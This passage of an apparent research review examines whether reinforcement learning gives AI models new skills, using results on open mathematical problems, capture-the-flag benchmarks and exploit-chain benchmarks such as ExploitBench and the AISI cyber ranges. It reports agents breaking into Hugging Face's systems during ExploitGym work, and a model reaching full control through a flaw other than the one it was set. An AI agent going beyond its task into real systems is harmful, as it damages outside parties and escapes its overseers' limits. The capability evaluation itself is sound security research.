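Models did worst when a task needed an idea or operation that their training had not supplied. Sun and colleagues trained a model to count possible words by going through cases, on problems such as how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. They then tested it on how many words of length n can be made from the letters a, b and c, with n − 1 copies of each available. Going through the cases becomes impractical as n grows. The better method is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use a single letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

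On most problems of this kind, success stayed near zero after reinforcement learning. The base model had done unusually well on one, finding the rank of a matrix, but training made it worse. The selection view would predict this. Training made the familiar method more likely, including on problems where it doesn't work, and the model seldom used the better method, so the verifier could seldom reward it.

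He, Li and colleagues found a similar but less severe result. They took models trained on whole tasks and tested them on new tasks that needed unfamiliar skills, such as arranging points in several dimensions or translating a story about hospital appointments into a formal structure. Performance on these new tasks improved only modestly.

In these experiments, reinforcement learning taught small models to combine steps they already knew in ways they had not practised, as long as training rewarded some combinations. It did little to teach them steps they lacked. Combining known steps in new ways counts as transfer under the definition of composition used here, and it is hard to describe as only selecting old skills. But the new skill was usually a way of carrying the result of one step into the next, and no model had to invent anything comparable to subtracting the three unwanted words.

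### The evidence from mathematics

Much larger models solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on new ideas. Mathematics also has excellent verifiers in programs such as Lean, which check every step of a proof written in their language and accept or reject the whole.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. This is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. On 20 November, the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all, fell to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a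 crude metric, and it does give a short trick the same weight as a new theory. But no reasonable weighting would make this increase disappear.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all numbers or all shapes, and a program that tries enough candidates might find one without understanding why it works. A general proof has to cover infinitely many cases, so an AI system can't find one by testing cases until something passes. The share of counterexamples is only a rough guide to understanding, though, since some counterexamples take great insight to construct and some proofs are routine.

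OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives more detail on how much searching was involved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. Of these results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 78, or 21%, were counterexamples. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt.

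Leech and colleagues estimate that a result took very roughly one to 20 million tokens on average. A 50-page paper might take 50,000 tokens to write, so even 20 million would be enough for only about 400 complete drafts. The model can't have found such proofs by writing them out blindly until one was correct. It may well have tried and abandoned many partial ideas, but something was guiding its choice of them. It also fully solved about 6% of a long list of open problems, which is far too many for luck.

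The role of the proof checker, Lean, is uncertain. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI says that for the ten results it published in August, the model first found the arguments, people then worked with it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model formalized the proofs afterwards. In October, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean therefore confirmed many of these results, but this doesn't show that its passes and failures led the model to them. The model must have judged for itself which lines of argument were promising, or had help from some other check.

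Several of the results look like large-scale composition. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found it, along with two papers that apply it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Another of the October papers proves that a large region contains none of the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis is about. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. These results recombine known parts, but much of what mathematicians do is find parts that fit, and nobody had found them for these problems.

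At least one result seems to go further. Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They could not settle the same question for fractions, because the obvious route required picking out the whole numbers among the fractions with formulas of a restricted kind, and nobody could find a way to do that. The October proof avoids that step. Sun and colleagues' small model almost never gave up a natural approach for one that works. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do many other things. If so, the papers contain reusable knowledge, however the model arrived at it.

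These results refute the claim that AI systems can only repeat solutions people have already found, but they don't show that reinforcement learning created the ability. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how they trained the models, and at least three explanations fit the results. The models may have developed new methods during reinforcement learning, as Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model did. The base models may have learned the methods from pretraining on far more mathematics, and reinforcement learning may have made them use those methods reliably. Or the models may have learned from worked examples written by experts or, as in distillation, by other models. The published papers would look the same in each case. The prompts are public for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't judge how much guidance the other prompts contained.

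The distinction between creating and selecting skills also becomes less useful when the base model's chance of success is extremely small. Yue and colleagues concede that with astronomically many attempts, even choosing words at random would produce a correct solution, so every proof is in some sense already available to the base model. Suppose training raises the chance of a particular proof from one in a billion to one in ten. Nobody could have obtained that proof from the base model in practice, so it seems perverse to say that training only selected it.

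A laboratory could test which description fits its own model by giving the same problems to the version from before reinforcement learning, with a realistic number of attempts at each. Leech and colleagues' rough figures imply a cost of $100 to $1,000 per result, so 256 attempts at each of the 372 problems would cost between about $10 million and $95 million. Testing a random sample of 20 problems would cost about a twentieth as much. If the earlier model solved most of them, selection would be a good description of reinforcement learning's contribution. If it solved none, the laboratory would have good evidence that later training had added something, but it would still have to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any worked examples the model had studied during that training.

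## Capture-the-flag agents on altered and unseen challenges

Capture-the-flag challenges are convenient for studying transfer because an experimenter can alter one or write a new one and still score the agent by whether it finds the flag. Most published scores, though, come from three fixed, public sets. InterCode-CTF contains 100 challenges from picoCTF, an educational site for high-school students. NYU CTF Bench has 200 from a university-level competition, and Cybench has 40 from four professional competitions. All three include challenges in cryptography, digital forensics, websites, and compiled programs that the solver has to reverse-engineer or exploit.

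### Current scores

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 87% of InterCode-CTF, 30% of Cybench and 18% of NYU CTF Bench. By July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) had reported Cybench scores of 94.1% for GPT-5.5 and about 86% for DeepSeek v4 Flash and Kimi K3. The website AI World reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge at the first attempt, and that Anthropic had already called the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression".

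Agents have improved on other challenges too. In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, people almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI tools. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and it solved each one in under an hour.

A score can also depend on things other than skill. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench in Kassianik and colleagues' tests because it refused all 117 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% at first and 87.2% in a later test, after the evaluators' account had passed an OpenAI verification check. The number of tries also matters. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at 96.3% on OpenAI's own set of professional challenges, but this is a pass@12 score, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 tries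 succeeds. An agent could reach it by solving each challenge 24% of the time.

Even a perfect score on a public set would be weak evidence of transfer, since contestants publish their solutions and models may have been trained on them. Kassianik and colleagues tested for this kind of memorization on a different public exercise, in which the solver answers questions about a recorded break-in by searching the victim's logs. They asked the questions without providing the logs or any tools. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still earned between 50% and 55% of the points. Fable 5 earned 88% with the logs but only 15% without them, so the answers don't seem easy to guess. The researchers say the results are consistent with contamination but don't establish how it happened.

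A challenge set also can't distinguish between models that all score near the maximum. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the released version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were too close to saturation to show it. Anthropic has also entered Claude in live competitions, where the new puzzles have no published solutions, though they may still resemble old ones.

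### One challenge in 24 versions

Honarvar and colleagues instead altered 16 existing Python challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. Leading models could already solve all of them. Their software, Evolve-CTF, rewrites a challenge without changing what its program does, so the original solution still works. It then runs a known solution to confirm this.

The software can rename everything in the program. It can add loops, conditions, functions or comments that have no effect, either one kind at a time or all four together. It can also pass the result through an obfuscator, a separate tool that scrambles and compresses code to make it unreadable directly. Six choices of addition (including none), two of naming and two of obfuscation make 24 versions of each challenge. Thirteen configurations of nine models from 2025 tried every version five times, with a limit of 200,000 tokens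 per try.

| Version of the challenge | Tries that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| All four additions and new names | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated | 28.4% |
| Added conditions, then obfuscated | 22.9% |

Renaming made almost no difference, so these agents were not relying on informative names. Surface changes hurt the performance of Lu and colleagues' models far more, but unlike these agents, those models couldn't run the code.

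Combining the additions reduced success more than expected from their separate effects. If those effects had been independent, the agents would have solved about 82% of the combined versions, but they solved 64%. This happened even though Evolve-CTF used fewer additions of each kind in the combined versions to keep the programs from growing too long.

The agents used tools almost twice as often on the combined versions as on the originals (8,776 times versus 4,440). Much of the increase came from searching the code for relevant passages and reading only the lines around them, similar to how human reverse engineers work. Setting the models to reason for longer had little effect on their success.

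### Missing understanding or missing budget

Three of the 16 challenges inflate the scores on obfuscated versions. They only require the agent to run the supplied program, which it can do without reading the code, and nearly every agent solved all versions of them. If those three are counted as always solved, the agents solved only about 12% of the other 13 challenges in obfuscated form, compared with 56% in the versions with all four additions.

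Despite the large drop, the agents seldom submitted wrong flags. Honarvar and colleagues found that 97.9% of failures occurred because the agent reached the token limit, and only 1.1% because it gave three wrong answers. They conclude that the changes made the agents work harder rather than reason incorrectly. This may be right, but an agent searching blindly would also fail by running out of tokens, so the figure alone doesn't rule out that the agents never understood the challenges.

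Two runs by DeepSeek V3.2 on the same obfuscated challenge are more informative. In one, the model wrote a program to unpack the code and then solved the challenge fairly easily. In the other, its unpacking program had a syntax error, and the model tried several useless approaches before writing a correct version. By then it had used most of its tokens, and the run failed. The successful run suggests that the model could solve the challenge once it could read the code. The failed run shows poor understanding of why the model's own program hadn't worked, which is separate from understanding the challenge.

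Missing tools and a small budget probably explain most of the drop. A human expert couldn't read the obfuscated code either, and would probably look for a tool to unpack it. Heelan's agents had 30 million tokens per run, 150 times as many as these agents had. Kassianik and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 solved 55.6% of Cybench with a limit of $0.80 per challenge and 74.4% with a limit of $2.10. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving the agents the unpacked code and a larger budget. If they still failed, a lack of understanding would be the likelier cause.

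The drop to 64% is harder to excuse because the agents could read that code. Someone who understood the program would eventually see that the additions do nothing. Checking this takes time, though, and the token limit may have mattered here too.

The high scores on renamed challenges could also come from memory. All 24 versions have the same solution, so an agent that remembered a published one could use it on every version it could read. Evolve-CTF tests whether agents depend on the appearance of the code, but not whether they notice when the flaw itself has changed and the old solution no longer works. Testing that would be harder to automate, because each altered flaw would need its own known solution.

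### From trained challenges to untrained ones

Evolve-CTF tests finished models, so it can't show what their training contributed. Other researchers have trained agents on some challenges and tested them on others. Their results depend heavily on how much the test challenges differed from the training challenges.

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, controlled this difference unusually well. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to gain full control of a practice computer from a limited account. They first trained it to imitate successful runs by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning with an automatic check of whether it had gained control. A generator built the practice computers from ten families of security weakness, leaving out the passwords, file locations and other details used in the final test.

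That test used 12 computers. Ten had weaknesses from the trained families, one had a simple weakness that the generator did not produce, and one had a weakness from a family that the researchers had withheld from training. The base model succeeded in 40.8% of runs, and the success rate rose to 79.2% after imitation and 93.3% after reinforcement learning. The fully trained model succeeded in all ten runs on each of 11 computers, but in only two of ten on the computer with the weakness from the withheld family.

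Normann and colleagues conclude that transfer held within families but not across them. This follows from the results, although one withheld family can't show how general the limit is. A larger model without this training, Gemma 4 31B, solved the withheld task every time, so it was solvable. In the failed runs, the small model recognised the weakness and usually got part of the way, but it could not finish or recover from actions that didn't work.

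Longer training also seemed to make the agent worse on new computers from the trained families. In one version of reinforcement learning, the agent earned a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. Its success rate on new computers reached 90% and then fell to 75%, while its rate on the training computers stayed high. Normann and colleagues think the bonus led it to try familiar exploits before seeing any evidence they would work. Without the bonus, the success rate on new computers fell only from 88% to 83%, which could be chance in tests of 100 runs.

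Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, tested a model on tasks further from its training data. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on puzzles from their generator, Random-Crypto, which produces 50 types of cryptographic puzzle. They trained it in three ways: without hints, with hints throughout, or with hints only at first. A correct flag earned a reward of 1, and the model could earn up to 0.8 more for using the right answer format, making valid tool requests and writing code that ran. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight tries, with the reported change in percentage points.

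| Training | New puzzles from the generator | picoCTF | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 88% (+78) | 8% (+1) | 3% (−1) |
| Hints throughout | 90% (+80) | 18% (+11) | 4% (0) |
| Hints, then none | 90% (+80) | 18% (+11) | 19% (+15) |

The gains in the first column are large, but they were measured on easy puzzles from the same generator as the training set. Their exact size is also unclear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 10% in one place and 35% in another.

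Muzsai and colleagues claim that the skill carries over to other domains. The model trained without hints does not support this, since its scores on the two outside tests hardly changed. The other two models each solved about 13 more of the 120 picoCTF challenges, many of which are unrelated to cryptography. This is some evidence of transfer, but the models may just have become better at operating the tools. During training, the share of the model's code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps.

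The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each question had four to eight options. If only one was correct, a model that guessed at random eight times would be right at least once on 66% to 90% of the questions. The best of the trained models scored 19%, so the test probably measured its ability to give a usable answer more than its knowledge of cryptography.

Xiaomi tried a similar approach with a much larger model. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, security tasks made up 4% of the reinforcement learning. In each task, the agent had to produce an input that triggered a particular known bug, and the verifier checked that the program failed in the right way and place. CyberGym tests this skill, whereas ExploitBench and ExploitGym test exploitation.

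| Benchmark | MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | MiMo-V2.6 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

Xiaomi describes reproducing bugs as a foundation for developing exploits, and the higher scores on both exploit benchmarks are consistent with this. But 68% of the reinforcement learning consisted of programming tasks, and Xiaomi later trained the model to imitate several specialised models. The comparison with the older model doesn't separate the effect of the security tasks from the effects of these other changes.

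The smaller Flash model reproduces bugs as well as the Pro model does, but it scores only about half as much on ExploitBench and a third as much on ExploitGym. Mastering the trained skill was not enough to make the two models equally good at exploitation. The difference must come from the Pro model's greater size or from something else it had learned.

Practice at programming doesn't always help with security. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that other researchers had trained to repair software, using three public sets of capture-the-flag challenges. The smaller model solved none of them. The larger one solved 12.7%, while a general model of the same size solved 23.2%. The paper concludes that software repair skills do not transfer to security, but it also reports that the smaller model failed to follow basic instructions, so its score of zero is weak evidence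 that it knew nothing useful about security.

### Learning from explanations and from success

A flag shows that an attempt worked, but a written solution can also explain why. A model that learns from explanations might therefore do better on unfamiliar challenges. CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero seem to allow a direct comparison, because largely the same researchers trained the same base models and tested them on the same three public challenge sets.

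CTF-Dojo is a collection of 658 working challenges. Zhuo and colleagues had two models attempt them, kept runs that captured the flag, and trained smaller models to imitate 486 of these runs. Cyber-Zero started from 6,188 written solutions by human contestants instead of working challenges. One model played the contestant without seeing the solution, while another had the solution and simulated the computer's responses, sometimes giving a hint. The researchers kept simulated runs that ended with the right flag and trained models on 9,464 of them.

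| Size of the trained model | Untrained | CTF-Dojo | Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

For the largest model, the difference between the two methods is about five of the 323 test challenges. Both projects removed the test challenges or competitions from their training data, so the gains are evidence of transfer to new challenges. The test setting was moderately different from training, since the new challenges came from the same broad categories and the agents used the same kind of harness. The gains don't establish Cyber-Zero's further claim that its models learned "fundamental cybersecurity reasoning patterns", because the models might have improved partly by learning to use the harness and avoid getting stuck.

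The comparison provides very little evidence about the effect of explanations. Cyber-Zero had about 19 times as many runs, from a much wider range of challenges. CTF-Dojo also used written solutions, sometimes giving one as a hint to the models that produced its runs, but the researchers removed these hints before training. The models trained on Cyber-Zero never read the human explanations. In both projects, the trained models imitated runs that reached the right flag, and explanations had helped other models produce those runs.

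Before their reinforcement learning, Normann and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They trained copies of their model, each on 2,000 successful runs by the same teacher model. In some runs the teacher could see a reference solution, and in others it had to find its own. They also varied how much of the teacher's written reasoning they kept. Success rates on new computers from the trained families were as follows.

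| Reasoning kept | Teacher had the solution | Teacher had no solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| A short version | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| All of it | 65.2% | 73.2% |

The full reasoning helped a lot, perhaps because it showed the student why the teacher took each step. It was less useful when the teacher had been given the solution. A teacher that knows the answer can go straight to it, so the student sees less of how to explore an unfamiliar computer and recover from mistakes. This is a good reason to distinguish explanations of how to find a flaw from explanations of the finished solution. But examples with full reasoning also contain more text to learn from, and the tests covered only families the student had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of training helps most with an unfamiliar weakness.

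In Muzsai and colleagues' experiments, the models that received hints did better on picoCTF than the one that learned from success alone, which seems to conflict with Normann and colleagues' results. But the hints helped the student find solutions during reinforcement learning, whereas Normann and colleagues gave the solution to a teacher. Muzsai and colleagues also did only one training run for each method.

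A direct experiment would train three copies of one model on the same challenges with the same amount of computation. One copy would study written explanations, another would learn only from captured flags, and the third would do both. The experiment would then test each copy on altered versions of the training challenges, new challenges from the same families, and challenges from withheld families. If explanations teach something more general than success does, the copies that studied them should outperform the flag-only copy by the widest margin on the withheld families.

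## Exploit chains built by AI agents

A woman locked out of her house knows that her neighbour keeps a ladder for picking apples, and that one of her own upstairs windows doesn't latch. Neither fact alone gets her inside. To combine them, she has to see the ladder as a way to reach a window, and know things about it that apple-picking may never have required, such as whether it is long enough.

Each part of an exploit chain has to supply what the next part needs, so an agent building one must know each part well enough to use it for a new purpose. An agent that knows only that a certain input crashes a program can crash it again, but can't tell what else the flaw is good for.

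An agent can also complete a chain by following a familiar route, since experts have published many chains and attacks on the same program often end in much the same way. Or it can search for one part at a time, if it gets feedback confirming each part. For a chain of four parts, with a one in ten chance of guessing each, this feedback cuts the average number of tries from about 10,000 to about 40.

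### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley's benchmark, ExploitBench, tests whether agents can build exploit chains in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It uses 41 real flaws that V8's developers have since fixed. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw, the fix, and the usual tools for building and debugging V8, but no example exploit. V8's normal defences stay on, whereas they were off in ExploitGym's main experiment.

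The benchmark's 16 capabilities fall into five tiers. The agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, and use it to gain some control over V8's sandbox, an isolated area of memory meant to contain any damage. It then has to gain general capabilities that work outside the sandbox, and finally full control, which means running code of its choice.

An agent can submit its work any number of times, and after each submission it learns which capabilities it has demonstrated. Capabilities from separate submissions count together, so the agent can test parts separately before joining them. A run lasts at most 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. Lee and Brumley ran each of nine models three times on every flaw and credited it with anything it achieved in any run. The table gives the number of flaws on which each model reached each tier.

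| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Inside the sandbox | General capabilities | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
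| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reaching the faulty code is fairly easy because the fix shows where it is. Of the eight publicly available models, most got little further, and only GPT-5.5 ever got past the sandbox. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, took full control on 18 flaws.

The sandbox was the hardest barrier for Mythos Preview too. The model escaped the sandbox on 21 of the 35 flaws (60%) where it had gained some control inside it, and went on to gain full control on 18 of those 21 (86%). Lee and Brumley report an escape rate close to 100%, but they calculate it only from the flaws on which the model escaped.

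They doubt that the weaker models ran out of turns, since failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. In a second version of the experiment, the software prompted models to continue if they stopped early and to submit whatever they had. GPT-5.5 then gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini fell from 16 to 8. Still, only Mythos Preview took full control. GPT-5.5 took full control on one flaw when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

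They also argue, less convincingly, that each stage takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, which would make extra turns nearly useless. But on the flaws where Mythos Preview succeeded, it had its first capabilities inside the sandbox within about 40 turns, more by turn 60, and full control between turns 110 and 200. That growth is much slower than tenfold per stage, so a longer limit might help a model that doesn't give up.

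The public models' results depended heavily on the type of flaw. They did best on flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs. They never gained control inside the sandbox through flaws in the compiler, which translates JavaScript into faster code while a program runs. Lee and Brumley explain that the code behind a WebAssembly flaw is small and in one place, and that the route from the flaw to an exploit is short and well documented. Exploiting a compiler flaw requires reasoning about several rounds of translation and when each one happens.

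Of Mythos Preview's 18 successes, six involved WebAssembly flaws, three involved compiler-related flaws, and nine involved flaws from an older group. It could evidently handle all three groups, although these counts don't show whether they were equally easy for it.

### Transfer from one flaw to another

An agent that had learned a recipe for one kind of flaw should succeed on that kind and fail on others, and the public models' results roughly fit this pattern. Mythos Preview succeeded on a wider range of flaws, which is better evidence that it could apply general knowledge of V8. But all 41 flaws are in V8, and the last stages of an attack on it probably have a lot in common, so an agent that has learned those stages can reuse them each time. The 18 successes are therefore evidence of transfer between flaws in V8, and much weaker evidence of transfer to other programs.

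Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence about a very different kind of program, smart contracts, which hold and move money on a blockchain. They tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read about those attacks. Given eight tries at each contract in a simulation, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12.

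Recall is harder to rule out in ExploitBench, because its flaws are public and people have written about them. Lee and Brumley's software checks each submission three times and rearranges the computer's memory between checks, so an exploit that relies on a fixed location fails. In the main experiment, 429 submissions contained fixed values of this kind, and none earned credit. This stops an agent from copying numbers but not from following a remembered method. Lee and Brumley say that the successful agents drew on known techniques, as human researchers do, and did not reproduce known exploits word for word, but they don't claim to have ruled out recall in every case. Brumley, writing for his company Bugcrowd, gives an example of Mythos Preview doing well on a flaw that has no public exploit.

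Mythos Preview exploited one of the flaws with a technique that nobody had published. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he and another expert had once discussed the same plan and "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones depended partly on chance.

This is good evidence of composition, since the model had no published example of the whole plan to follow. Making an exploit reliable also usually requires predicting how the target will behave. However, the benchmark gives credit only for exploits that pass all three checks, so it rewarded continued work until the exploit was reliable. The experts had also thought of the plan but rejected it because of the work involved, which is much less of an obstacle for an agent that doesn't get bored. Brumley judges Mythos Preview comparable to a well-trained specialist,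 but not yet equal to the best human experts.

ExploitBench's feedback also makes the search much easier than a single pass or fail would. The agent learns when part of its exploit works, much as someone opening the faulty lock hears a click when one dial is right. It can also watch the program run in a debugger, which is more informative than a click. So the results don't show that an agent could find these chains if it learned only whether the whole exploit had worked. ExploitGym comes closer to testing that, because it gives no credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview still completed 157 of ExploitGym's tasks through the intended flaw, but it could debug its work there too, and it faced fewer defences.

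Models released since then score much higher. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took full control in at least one of five attempts for each of the 41 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. On the same benchmark, OpenAI lists average scores, which include partial credit, of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5.

The perfect score includes at least one attempt in which GPT-6 Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given. It recalled a different flaw from memory and took control through that instead. Mythos Preview had used the original flaw to carry out the plan that Lee thought too complex. OpenAI gives this attempt as an example of how familiarity with old flaws may have inflated the score.

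The incident also indicates that an agent can pass the benchmark by taking control through a flaw other than the intended one, although Lee and Brumley argue that their checks need no separate judge of which flaw the agent used. Some of Mythos Preview's 18 successes could have happened this way. GPT-6 Astra's 39.0% on flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 is a better guide to how it handles an unfamiliar flaw.

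### Where Mythos Preview's skills came from

Anthropic first described Mythos Preview's skills in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Opus 4.6 on known flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, models tried to crash open-source programs through about 7,000 entry points. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6 gained full control of none. Mythos Preview also wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities.

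Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, training in ordinary programming carried over to one of the hardest specialities in computer security, which would be large-scale transfer.

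The statement is open to some interpretation, because a model that nobody trained to write exploits could still have practised finding and repairing flaws, and its pretraining data would have included many published exploits. Some laboratories train models directly on exploitation. Bugcrowd sells environments in which agents try to find, exploit and repair real flaws and learn from whether they succeeded. It says its customers include leading AI laboratories but doesn't name them.

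Claude Opus 5, a later model, provides a partial test. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training it directly on offensive security tasks. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 finds flaws nearly as well as the more expensive Claude Mythos 5 but is much worse at turning them into exploits. This might suggest that general training helps more with finding flaws than with building exploit chains.

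However, Opus 5 is also far better at exploitation than earlier models. It succeeded on 22.0% of ExploitGym, compared with 1.7% for Opus 4.6. The two models were tested under different limits, but the gap seems too large for that to explain. So general improvements probably carry over to exploitation to a considerable degree. Mythos 5's remaining lead could come from specific training, a larger model, or both.

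Mythos Preview's successes also took a lot of searching. Carlini and colleagues ran their system about a thousand times on the OpenBSD operating system, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Within a run, the search was far from blind, since the model typically read the code, hypothesized a possible flaw, and then ran the program to test it, much as human reverse engineers do.

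Mythos Preview's severity ratings are further evidence of understanding, because rating a flaw means predicting what an attacker could do with it. Professional reviewers gave the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level in 98%. If the reviewers saw the model's rating first, it may have influenced theirs. In one of its failures, the model found a serious flaw in software that keeps customers' systems apart in data centres, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

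Other companies' experience with Mythos Preview supports the claims about chaining flaws more than the claims about finding them. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks saw the model combine minor flaws into serious exploits. On curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a major advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less clear, since a large increase in spending could also explain how many it found.

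### Attacks with many stages

A chain inside one program is usually only part of an attack on an organisation. The attacker also has to move from one computer to another, using what they find on each one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on this with cyber ranges, simulated networks whose weaknesses form a sequence. *The Last Ones* represents a company network and takes 32 steps, while *Cooling Tower* represents an industrial control system and takes seven.

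In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones* in six of ten attempts and *Cooling Tower* in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in three of ten. Even if chance doesn't explain the gap on *The Last Ones*, the two models may differ less than it appears. If every step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, a 60% completion rate over the 32 steps of *The Last Ones* would require 98.4% reliability per step, and a 30% rate would require 96.3%.

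AISI notes that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent can usually try again after a failed step. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computation they used added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. This is how one would expect search to help when mistakes have few consequences.

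AISI has since built a harder range, a simulated company called Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

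Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this range were below about 78%, so luck is not a good explanation. However, the range is only one network. Thesis9 adds that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, that no security team was watching, and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the network was still too hard for it on every attempt.

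Agents can sometimes reach real networks too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026, agents working on ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Tests by the security company Irregular allow a rough comparison between single tasks and whole attacks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the following average success rates.

| Type of test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
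|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks in attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Separate tasks in avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Whole attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |

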